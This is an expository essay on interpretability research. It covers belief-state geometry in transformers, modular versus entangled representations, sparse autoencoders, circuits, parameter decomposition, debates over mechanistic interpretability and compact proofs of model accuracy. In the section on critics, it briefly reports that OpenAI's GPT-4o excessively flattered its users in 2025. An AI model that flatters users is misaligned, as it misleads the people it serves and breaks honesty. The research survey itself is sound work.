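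The way a transformer produces its forecast may be part of the explanation. Its last step adds up contributions to a score for each token, and the scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a shared constant. When the machines are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. A network that tracks the machines separately can therefore combine their forecasts by adding scores. The experiment also used only machines whose next-symbol forecast determines the belief about them, so it doesn't show whether a network would separate parts that, like the first bit in RRXOR, matter only for later tokens.

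### When separate beliefs lose information

Networks might also separate the parts when doing so makes their forecasts worse. To test this, Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1 and 50 percent of the tokens with random ones, depending on the run. An observer who is unsure whether a token was replaced has correlated beliefs about the parts, and tracking each part separately loses this correlation.

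At every noise level, the network's activity fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then gradually spread into more dimensions as training improved the forecasts. With up to 5 percent noise, the final network differed little from one trained without noise. With 10 percent or more, it used noticeably more dimensions, but even at 50 percent it looked more like the separate form than the joint one.

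Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate parts, meaning they tend to prefer such solutions even when others fit the data better. A simpler explanation is that networks learn large effects before small ones. Learning the probabilities for each machine on its own may give most of the possible improvement in the forecasts, with the correlations between machines adding a little more. The noisy runs fit both explanations. To tell them apart, we would need a process in which the correlation between two parts matters more to the forecasts than either part alone. The "football" example in the previous section has this property, because a reader learns from the word only how the writer and the subject are correlated.

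Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward, gave weaker results. In a simple recurrent network with 32 memory units, 10 dimensions accounted for about 95 percent of the variation. With 64 units, it took about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, already used extra dimensions with 32 units. In every network tested, linear probes could recover the five beliefs, and the activity was closer to the separate form than to the joint one. A recurrent network with 256 units also stayed closer to the separate form, although it had room for the joint belief.

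### Agents that respond to each other

Ehrlich and colleagues extended the test to agents in a feedback loop. One loop joined a Mess3 agent to a simpler two-state agent, and each agent's behaviour depended on the other's last symbol. They trained a four-layer transformer on eight-token sequences in which each token recorded both agents' symbols. A linear probe recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992.

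That number overstates what the network learned. When the two agents swapped places in the loop, a probe of the untrained network already reached an R² of at least 0.83 for both, probably because even random weights pass on the latest tokens, which determine much of the belief. Training raised R² to at least 0.998. The drop in unexplained variance, from as much as 17 percent to at most 0.2 percent, is more informative.

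Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the network uses the beliefs by editing them. They estimated how the residual stream changes when the belief about one agent changes, then added the change that would replace this belief with one from another sequence. If the network uses the two beliefs separately, its forecast should now match the ideal forecast given the new belief about that agent and the old belief about the other. The edits closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original forecast and this target. Partial edits had intermediate effects, as expected.

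Ordinary probes were a poor guide to making these edits because they sometimes relied on faint directions in the residual stream that tracked the belief but hardly affected the forecast. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model of how beliefs produce activity. They made the edits after the last layer, so the results show that the network's output depends on the beliefs, but not how earlier layers calculate them.

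Editing worked less well in some loops, which contained a two-state agent called the simple nonunifilar source. In one of them, editing the belief about the Mess3 agent closed only 74 percent of the gap, and editing the belief about the source closed 90 percent. When the agents swapped places, editing the belief about the source closed 69 percent, but editing the belief about the Mess3 agent left the forecast 41 percent further from the target than no edit. A version of that edit that avoided the directions used for the source closed 14 percent of the gap. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why these loops behave differently. Overlap between the two agents' directions doesn't explain it alone, because the directions overlapped in the other loops too.

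Representing beliefs separately should save more dimensions as the number of agents grows. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on rings of two to five Mess3 agents, with 59,049 possible tokens in the five-agent case. For rings of three or more, the number of dimensions in the network's activity differed by at most one from the number needed for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents, which is 2.5 to 11 times as many.

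Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks on the process described earlier, in which hiding one agent's output prevents the beliefs from splitting. For each of five randomly drawn versions, they trained one network with both outputs visible and two with one output hidden. The number of dimensions needed for 95 percent of the variation averaged 16 with both outputs visible and about 27 with one hidden, and every network with a hidden output needed more than its fully informed counterpart. The difference disappeared when they counted the dimensions needed for 80 percent. The fully informed networks also used twice the 8 dimensions that the ideal beliefs need, so this count is only a rough measure of the belief's size.

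### Coarse structure and cellular automata

Networks may also pick up coarse descriptions of a process. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model with a setting that controls how much large-scale structure the process has. The transformer's internal representations change with this setting. The paper calls this preliminary evidence that training on such processes leads networks to form abstractions.

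Cellular automata are a harder test, because the network may have to carry out many steps of computation. In 2024, Mikhail Burtsev trained transformers on rows produced by many different rules. The transformers predicted the next row accurately, even under rules they hadn't seen in training, so they had to work out the rule from the rows they were given. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict several steps ahead without writing out the rows in between. Adding layers improved these longer forecasts, and so did training the transformers to output the rule as well.

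Training can also fail to find a small, modular solution that a network has room for. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon (2020) studied the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on how many of its eight neighbours are 1. They designed a small network that could run the game for a given number of steps. When they trained networks of the same shape from random weights, few learned to do it. Networks had to be several times larger to learn reliably, and in small networks, changing the sign of a single starting weight could determine whether training succeeded.

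Both studies mainly measured accuracy, as did the experiments by Finzi and colleagues on Rules 15, 30 and 54. Rule 90 would be a good test case for the dimension counts and edits described above, because its row contains two patterns that never interact. If a network had separated them, editing one pattern would not change the network's forecast of the other.

### Accurate networks with disordered insides

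In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture in different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. The first of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second, a network of the same shape, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

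The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but worked very differently. Each neuron has a value at every point in the picture, so the researchers could draw its activity as an image. In the network bred to produce a skull, many neurons showed clean, symmetrical shapes, and changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and changing one weight usually distorted the picture in several places at once. Kumar and colleagues call such representations fractured, because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

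The comparison covers only a few pictures, and training method isn't the only difference between the networks. The bred networks descended from a long line of networks that drew other pictures, and visitors may have favoured those whose offspring varied in interesting ways. The trained networks had to match a single fixed picture, and nothing rewarded them for drawing a skull with its mouth open. Still, the result shows that accurate output is weak evidence that a network has understandable parts. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but don't demonstrate, that large language models have the same problem.

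Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, the models nearly always proposed a legal next turn. A probe could identify the current intersection about 90% of the time, even for models trained only on shortest routes.

The researchers also tested whether a model treats two routes alike if they lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Such routes allow the same continuations, so a good predictor should put them in the same state, as an epsilon-machine merges pasts that have the same future. Models trained on shortest routes passed this test about a tenth of the time. A map reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over other streets. Forcing a model to take detours at 1 percent of turns reduced the share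 of trips it completed correctly from nearly all to about two thirds.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. The formula that best fitted its force predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

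This is weaker evidence of a poor model of the data than the incorrect maps are. An orbit follows an ellipse, so someone can predict a planet's position without calculating a force, as Kepler did before Newton. The best predictor has to store only what distinguishes one future from another, and that doesn't include the law behind the motion. The incorrect maps do affect prediction, because a model that is inconsistent about which turns are possible will make mistakes on some routes.

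### Why the results differ

The two bodies of work differ in several ways at once.

| | Belief experiments | Picture networks | Route models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresh sequences from a known random process | One picture per network | Routes on a real street map |
| Training | Gradient descent | Gradient descent, compared with breeding | Gradient descent |
| Size | Mostly under a million weights | Small enough to inspect every neuron | 89 million weights or more |
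| Hidden structure | A few machines with two to five states each | Symmetry and features such as a mouth | About 4,600 intersections |
| Test of structure | Probes, dimension counts, edits to beliefs | Individual neurons and weights | Agreement between equivalent routes, detours |

All three studies trained their networks by gradient descent, so the training method alone can't explain why only some of the networks have clear parts. The data are a more likely reason. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model on random walks through Manhattan instead of shortest routes, it passed the test of equivalent routes about half the time and handled detours much better. Shortest routes leave out most of the ways to reach an intersection, so a model can predict them well without learning that those ways are equivalent.

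The belief experiments covered their processes much more thoroughly. Ehrlich and colleagues trained the network for the first loop described above on 1.25 billion sequences of eight tokens. That loop uses six different tokens, so only about 1.7 million such sequences are possible, and each appeared in training more than 700 times on average. Such repetition can't explain the result for the five machines, which have about 10²¹ possible sequences of that length. That network had to rely on some regularity, although its training and test sequences came from the same process. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on automata also did well on typical strings but badly on strings with unusual numbers of 1s.

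A network could also be modular by some measures and not by others. Suppose a network stores the probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 for two coins as their sum, 1.1, in one neuron and their difference, 0.3, in another. Each neuron depends on both coins, so the network looks entangled if you inspect one neuron at a time. But a linear probe recovers both probabilities exactly, and an edit can change one probability without affecting the other. So the disorder that Kumar and colleagues saw in individual neurons is compatible with separate directions in the residual stream.

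The opposite mistake is also possible. A network could calculate the same belief in two different ways for different kinds of sequence, and a probe might decode the belief correctly in both cases. The network would then be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, although its dimension count might look ideal. The edits guard against this mistake better than probes do, but only if they cover both kinds of sequence.

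### What remains untested in large language models

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several large language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Moving a model's activity around this circle changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This shows that the models represent one concept with a simple geometry and use that representation, but it doesn't show that they keep beliefs about different parts of a text separate.

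Testing for separate beliefs is difficult because no one knows the ideal beliefs for ordinary text. In the experiments above, researchers fitted probes to beliefs they had calculated from a known process. Ehrlich and colleagues say the pivotal next step is to find beliefs without this knowledge. They also don't know which split a transformer would learn, since a process may split into parts in more than one way.

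Dimension counts also become less reliable in larger models. Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress them. It could do this through superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The number of dimensions that account for 95 percent of the variation would then no longer measure the number of features. Shai and colleagues argue that the limited space puts large models under extreme pressure to separate the parts of their data. This is a reason to expect separate parts where the data nearly split, but superposition would make them harder to find.

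Researchers also need to test the correlations between parts. They could give a model an ambiguous text about "football", change its representation of the writer's nationality from British to American, and check whether its predictions about the subject shift from soccer to American football. If they did, an analyst who assumed that changing the nationality would leave the predicted subject unchanged would get the model's behaviour wrong.

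## Taking a trained predictor apart

No one has a list of the parts of ordinary text, so anyone who takes a language model apart must first decide what counts as a part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how networks compute their outputs, have looked for parts in a network's activity, in the paths along which components influence each other, and in the weights. Some instead train the network so that its parts stay separate from the start.

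### Directions in the activity

A single neuron of a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons make poor parts. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the residual stream instead. It is a small network that learns to copy the vector h at one layer, using only a few items from a large dictionary of features. It first calculates a strength for every feature:

z = σ(Wh + b)

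Here W and b are learned numbers, and σ sets some strengths to zero, such as all the negative ones or all but the largest few. The autoencoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to approximate h. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

In this method, a part is one direction with a non-negative strength. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs.

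### Paths of influence

A circuit is a set of connections that a network uses for one behaviour. A standard example of such a behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The smallest version of GPT-2 has 32,491 connections between its input, attention heads, MLPs and output. Researchers change the names in the sentence, estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in the answer, and keep those that contribute most as the circuit. An attribution graph traces influence in a similar way for a single input, often between learned features instead of whole heads.

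The analyst has to choose what replaces a removed signal, how to score the answer and how many connections to keep. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of such settings, all taken from published software, on this one behaviour. Just under half produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections.

An attribution graph also omits what each component does with the signals it receives. It records only how strongly one component influenced another, so no one can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual estimates of influence can be too low. If an attention head is already fixed on one token, a small change to its input has almost no effect, although removing the input might have a large one.

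### Pieces of the weights

Activity is the result of a computation, while the weights carry it out. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. In the notation of *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), the matrix's output for an input x is approximately

y = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each piece reads how far x points along its direction v and writes that amount along its direction u. The number g is zero if the piece isn't needed for the current token.

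Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate g. They require the pieces to add up to almost exactly the original weights and penalize using many of them on any one token. The model's output must also stay nearly the same when they switch any combination of the unneeded pieces partly or fully off. They can't try every combination, so they try random ones and also search for the most damaging. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version without that search, recovered the known parts of toy models.

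In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 were needed to process an average token. Most pieces in the attention layers spread across several heads. For example, one pair of pieces makes several heads attend to recent tokens, so treating each head as a separate part would split this mechanism.

### Networks that come apart more easily

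In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. To find the circuit for a task, they froze as many components as possible at their average activity while keeping the error on the task below a fixed level. On average across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall prediction error.

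One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A neuron near the input detects a quotation mark, and another shows whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Together, the main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including these 9.

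*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But sparse models take a lot of compute to train and run, and Gao and colleagues couldn't yet scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary. Without such a link between the two models, we can't use a readable circuit in a sparse model to explain how a widely used model performs the same task.

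### How much behaviour survives

We can test a decomposition by running the model using only the decomposition's parts. The 67-million-parameter model had an average prediction error of 2.71. The decomposed version's error was 2.72 with all of its pieces switched on, and between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, with only the pieces that each token supposedly needed.

The error falls slowly late in training, so these small differences represent a lot of training. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, and 3.02 after 8 percent. When Bushnaq and colleagues left random amounts of the other pieces switched on, the error fell to 2.84, so some of the pieces their method classified as unnecessary were still helping the model predict.

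Average error can also hide rare failures. An automated search looked for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most damage. The relative entropy between the original and altered forecasts was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, by which point the altered model forecast something completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an analyst may never need to remove such a combination, but they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

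A good explanation should also predict failures no one has seen yet. Gao and colleagues found that one model determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

### Trading length for fidelity

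Suppose a network gives the correct plurals of 1,000 English nouns, and we want a short description of what it does. We can start with one rule and add more.

| Description | Lines | Nouns it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add -s | 1 | 150 |
| Also add -es after s, x, ch or sh | 2 | 80 |
| Also change -y after a consonant to -ies | 3 | 30 |
| Also list 30 irregular plurals, such as "children" | 33 | 0 |

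The second line corrects 70 nouns and the third corrects 50, but each of the last 30 lines corrects only one. If a wrong noun counts half as much as an extra line, the three-line description is best, with a total penalty of 3 + 15 = 18, compared with 33 for the full list. If a wrong noun counts twice as much as a line, the three-line description has a penalty of 63 and the full list is better. The best length for an explanation therefore depends on how much its errors matter.

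For a network, we have to count the dictionary as well as the features that are active on each token. Specifying which 64 of 16,384 features are active takes about 600 bits, and doubling the size of the dictionary adds about 64 more. A dictionary could even contain one feature for every training example. Each example would then need only one feature, but the dictionary would be as long as the training data and would give no information about new inputs.

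Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they shorten the description of the weights in use, which isn't the same as shortening the description of the computation. Two simple pieces can interact in a complicated way when their outputs pass through the same neuron.

### Changing one part

If a part of a model is separate from the rest, editing it should not change the model's other behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that helps the model complete emoticons after a colon. They edited the component's output so that the model would produce ":o", then measured how much the model's other predictions changed.

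Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to the weights. A correction trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but text elsewhere more. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit in both places. Knowing which part to edit therefore helped most when examples were scarce. They deliberately chose a task with few relevant pieces, so other edits may be harder to confine.

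### Finding the same parts twice

Other autoencoders can fall well below the 75 percent average for GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder uses at a time. About 64 percent of features were stable when it used 64, 56 percent when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256.

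Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, those that fail to reappear, also matter less to the model's forecasts. Removing them worsened the forecasts less than removing stable features did, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. Automatic labels described 39 percent of the unstable features in terms of word fragments, compared with 11 percent of the stable ones.

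The unstable features point in different directions from run to run, but together they span nearly the same subspace each time, so they are not just noise. Two surveyors could similarly draw different grids on the same field.

### Leftovers and splits

An autoencoder never copies a layer's activity perfectly, and the errors can make the model worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder left the model only as good as it had been after about 10 percent of its training. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, suggest that some of the activity is useful to the model but isn't made of sparse features. They add a small channel beside the autoencoder to carry that activity.

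A larger dictionary leaves less unexplained, but it can have separate features for things the model doesn't distinguish. For example, it might have one feature for commas in legal texts and another for commas in recipes, even if the model treats all commas alike. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries of two autoencoder-like methods from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion.

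Their own method found between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether they allowed half or four times as many as in their main experiment. This count uses a stricter definition of "in use" than the earlier figure of 10,000. The count barely changes because the method requires that unneeded pieces can stay on or off in any combination. Suppose the method replaced one piece with ten specialized copies and marked only one as needed for each token. Leaving the other nine on would make the output far too large, so training discourages such copies.

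### Explanations that contradict each other

Two different explanations of how a network works can pass the same tests. A network that detects whether two inputs differ might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it might check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small networks trained on this task. It finds that one network can contain many circuits that each perform the task perfectly, and that the same circuit can have several valid interpretations.

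Mahale tested whether different circuits at least support the same general conclusion. He used a fixed procedure to turn each circuit into the kind of statement EU law requires in the documentation of high-risk AI systems. About 48 percent of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44 percent in the late ones, so two analysts could file contradictory statements about the same model.

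Some of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, pairs of statements that mentioned only the layers still disagreed 27 percent of the time. For random circuits of the same size, the figure was 38 percent, so the methods do find something. Mahale also compared how the circuits behaved and found almost no agreement beyond chance, which suggests they weren't just different routes to the same result. His study covers one small model and one task, and other behaviours may have more stable circuits.

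### Features that are almost always on

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features that are rarely active, but some of their features respond to more than a tenth of all tokens. Many researchers suspected that training produced these dense features by accident. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the dense features' subspace from the model's activity and trained a new autoencoder on the rest, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features, dense ones still appeared.

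Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which the model needs almost everywhere.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* likewise finds that the subspace of such features is stable across training runs, although the individual features aren't. Other concepts need more than one dimension. The circle of weekdays in the previous section needs two, and an autoencoder that described it with seven separate features would not show that Monday follows Sunday.

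### Looking for subspaces instead of directions

The theory of belief states gives a reason to expect multi-dimensional parts with particular shapes. For a part with three hidden states, the beliefs should lie in a triangle, as they do for Mess3. If a text has several independent parts, Shai and colleagues predict one subspace for each, at right angles to the others. An analyst would therefore look for groups of features that together span a low-dimensional space, and check whether a position in that space represents a set of probabilities.

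Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief geometries in Google's Gemma-2-9B without knowing the hidden states. He grouped 16,384 autoencoder features by direction and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a shape with more corners. The method had already found all five hidden machines in a small network trained on a process built from them, but it recovered the network's beliefs about them only roughly (average R² of 0.61).

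In Gemma, 13 groups had a suitable shape. But several unrelated features could also fill a triangle if each covered a different region of it. To rule this out, Levinson checked whether position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of the three randomly assembled groups did.

Only one of the five also showed signs of affecting the model's output. Its corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person, and pushing the activity towards a corner changed the text as expected 42 percent of the time. But one random group reached 36 percent, and a language model acting as judge couldn't reliably recognize the second-person corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

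The evidence is better for text whose hidden process is known. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested six pretrained models on long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs, and the best R² for each combination of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief in the later layers with another one shifted the model's forecast to match the new belief, whereas inserting a random belief had no such effect.

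The models' actual forecasts were less impressive. The most closely studied model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Editing a belief also changes the next-letter forecast it contains, so the edits don't show whether the model uses the rest of the belief.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary language. A hidden process with eight states steered one model's writing, and a second model learned from the text. A probe could recover the ideal beliefs from the second model. But the probe worked almost as well on a control model that had encountered the eight states just as often without learning how one leads to the next, with an R² only about 0.08 lower. So researchers have found belief subspaces in pretrained models for artificial sequences, but only tentative signs of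 them for natural text.

### The case that the search is misguided

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers are looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Large networks are complex systems with countless weak connections, and scientists don't usually explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule of air. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough to keep in mind seems unlikely to capture what they do. A summary would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

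Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in the field. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. In an earlier study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns across many neurons that represent properties such as honesty, and changing those patterns directly.

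Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people built these networks and can inspect them completely. Biologists can't do that with a living cell, yet they still look for mechanisms. He also lists improvements that came from studying the insides of networks, such as better ways to represent a token's position.

The argument about length has a gap, because people can understand a large system without holding all of it in mind. Listing which 205 of the 10,000 pieces a token needs takes only about 180 bytes. An analyst could look up each piece separately, as an engineer looks up the parts of an aircraft, provided the separate explanations still hold when combined, which Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet achieved. The comparison with weather is also weaker than it seems, because even forecasters' coarse descriptions of the atmosphere, which ignore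 molecules, are far too long for anyone to keep in mind.

The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. The three-line description of plurals predicts "childs", and we could correct it only by adding exceptions one by one. If a model's dangerous behaviour depends on thousands of rare exceptions, an accurate explanation will be long. Starting from high-level patterns doesn't avoid this problem, since a summary of a model's honesty can miss exceptions too.

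The critics are also right that practical results have been limited. Potts concedes that most gains in safety have come from testing behaviour and adjusting training. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, no analysis of its circuits helped anyone foresee or fix the problem, as far as the public knows. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it can measure progress. This shift fits the evidence better than abandoning the search for parts or expecting a complete account soon.

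### Separable parts and understandable parts

A part is separable if we can change or remove it without disturbing the others. It is understandable if a person can describe what it does and use that description to predict its effects. The tests above mostly measure separability, so a part can pass them without being understandable.

Sun and colleagues found dense features in Gemma 2 2B with no clear pattern in the texts that activate them, but removing some of these features changed how confident the model was about the next token. The researchers could tell what those features did only by looking at their effects.

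Other dense features change their meaning from one text to the next. In one text, a pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the model's activity towards one feature of the pair, and a language model then judged whether the resulting text matched that feature's examples. The judging model couldn't decide in 4 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 percent when they came from other texts. The pair may track whichever topic is current, so a fixed label would be wrong for most texts.

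A convincing label for a feature isn't evidence that the feature is a real part of the predictor. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which automatic methods found plausible labels for features of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Even with a correct description of a part, we may not be able to predict what it will do. Suppose a network contained a separate module that ran Rule 110. We could state the rule in one sentence and test it on any row, but we would probably still have to run the module to find its output after a million steps.

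## Whether a predictor must have a short explanation

A large network can have a very short description. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that the rules of a few board games, a training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero exactly. But to learn something about AlphaZero from this description, you would have to repeat the training. A useful explanation has to be quick to use as well as short, and a predictor's success may not guarantee that such an explanation exists.

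### Wolfram's minimal models

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that a predictor need not have a short explanation. He replaces the neural network with a grid of cells that he fills in row by row, as in an elementary cellular automaton, except that each cell can follow either of two rules. The goal might be a pattern that grows from a single 1 and dies out after exactly 40 steps. Training switches the rule at one random cell, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats.

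This procedure often succeeds, but the successful grids look complicated, differ from run to run and have no recognizable mechanism. Wolfram concludes that training works by trying out irreducible computations until some happen to fit together, much as a builder can make a wall from irregular stones, rather than by building a solution from parts made for the job. If so, we could confirm that a trained network works, but there may be no general explanation of how it works, apart from occasional pockets of reducibility.

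The grids show that a search can succeed without producing anything understandable, but not that training a network usually has this result. A pattern that lasts exactly 40 steps has no regularity for the grid to learn, so any combination of rules that produces it will do, and most such combinations are probably messy. When the data has regularities, training can lead to something simpler, as when transformers learned to track five hidden machines separately. Failing to see a mechanism is also only weak evidence that no short explanation exists, since Rule 90 looks disordered from a random start but still has a shortcut.

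### Proving that a network is accurate

At least one kind of trained transformer has a short explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent, and they all learned much the same method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. Even if the other three numbers are all one smaller than the largest, the largest gets 53 percent of the attention.

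The researchers measured how much this explanation helped by using it to prove that the networks are accurate. Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism has to run a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the numbers other than the largest and the last are all equal, it is also right when they are mixed, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the rule that larger numbers get more weight, and assume the worst case for everything the rule doesn't cover.

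| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention rule | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because the explanation is slightly incomplete, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't show how they combine has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, this allowance grew to many times the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in larger networks.

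*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of any mechanistic explanation and lists two later applications. In one, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. These networks are tiny compared with a language model.

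### Reasons that are not proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, has taken this approach, starting from an essay by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gowers asked why his colleagues believed, without proof, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π. He answered that if the digit 3 made up 11 percent of them, there would have to be a reason, and nothing suggests one. Under what he called the no-coincidence principle, anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason, although the reason may fall short of a proof.

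The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The inputs and outputs are strings of 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,000 matches. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with no matches must have some special structure. For example, it might flip every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

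According to the conjecture, a single program, called a verifier, can recognize every such structure if it gets a hint. The verifier receives a circuit and the hint, which is a string of advice, and must finish in polynomial time. It must meet two conditions.

- For every circuit with no matches, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does.

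For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could be that each output bit is the opposite of the corresponding input bit.

This advice is weaker than a proof, because the verifier may also accept a few circuits that do have matches. If we changed 99 percent to 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that whenever a problem with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

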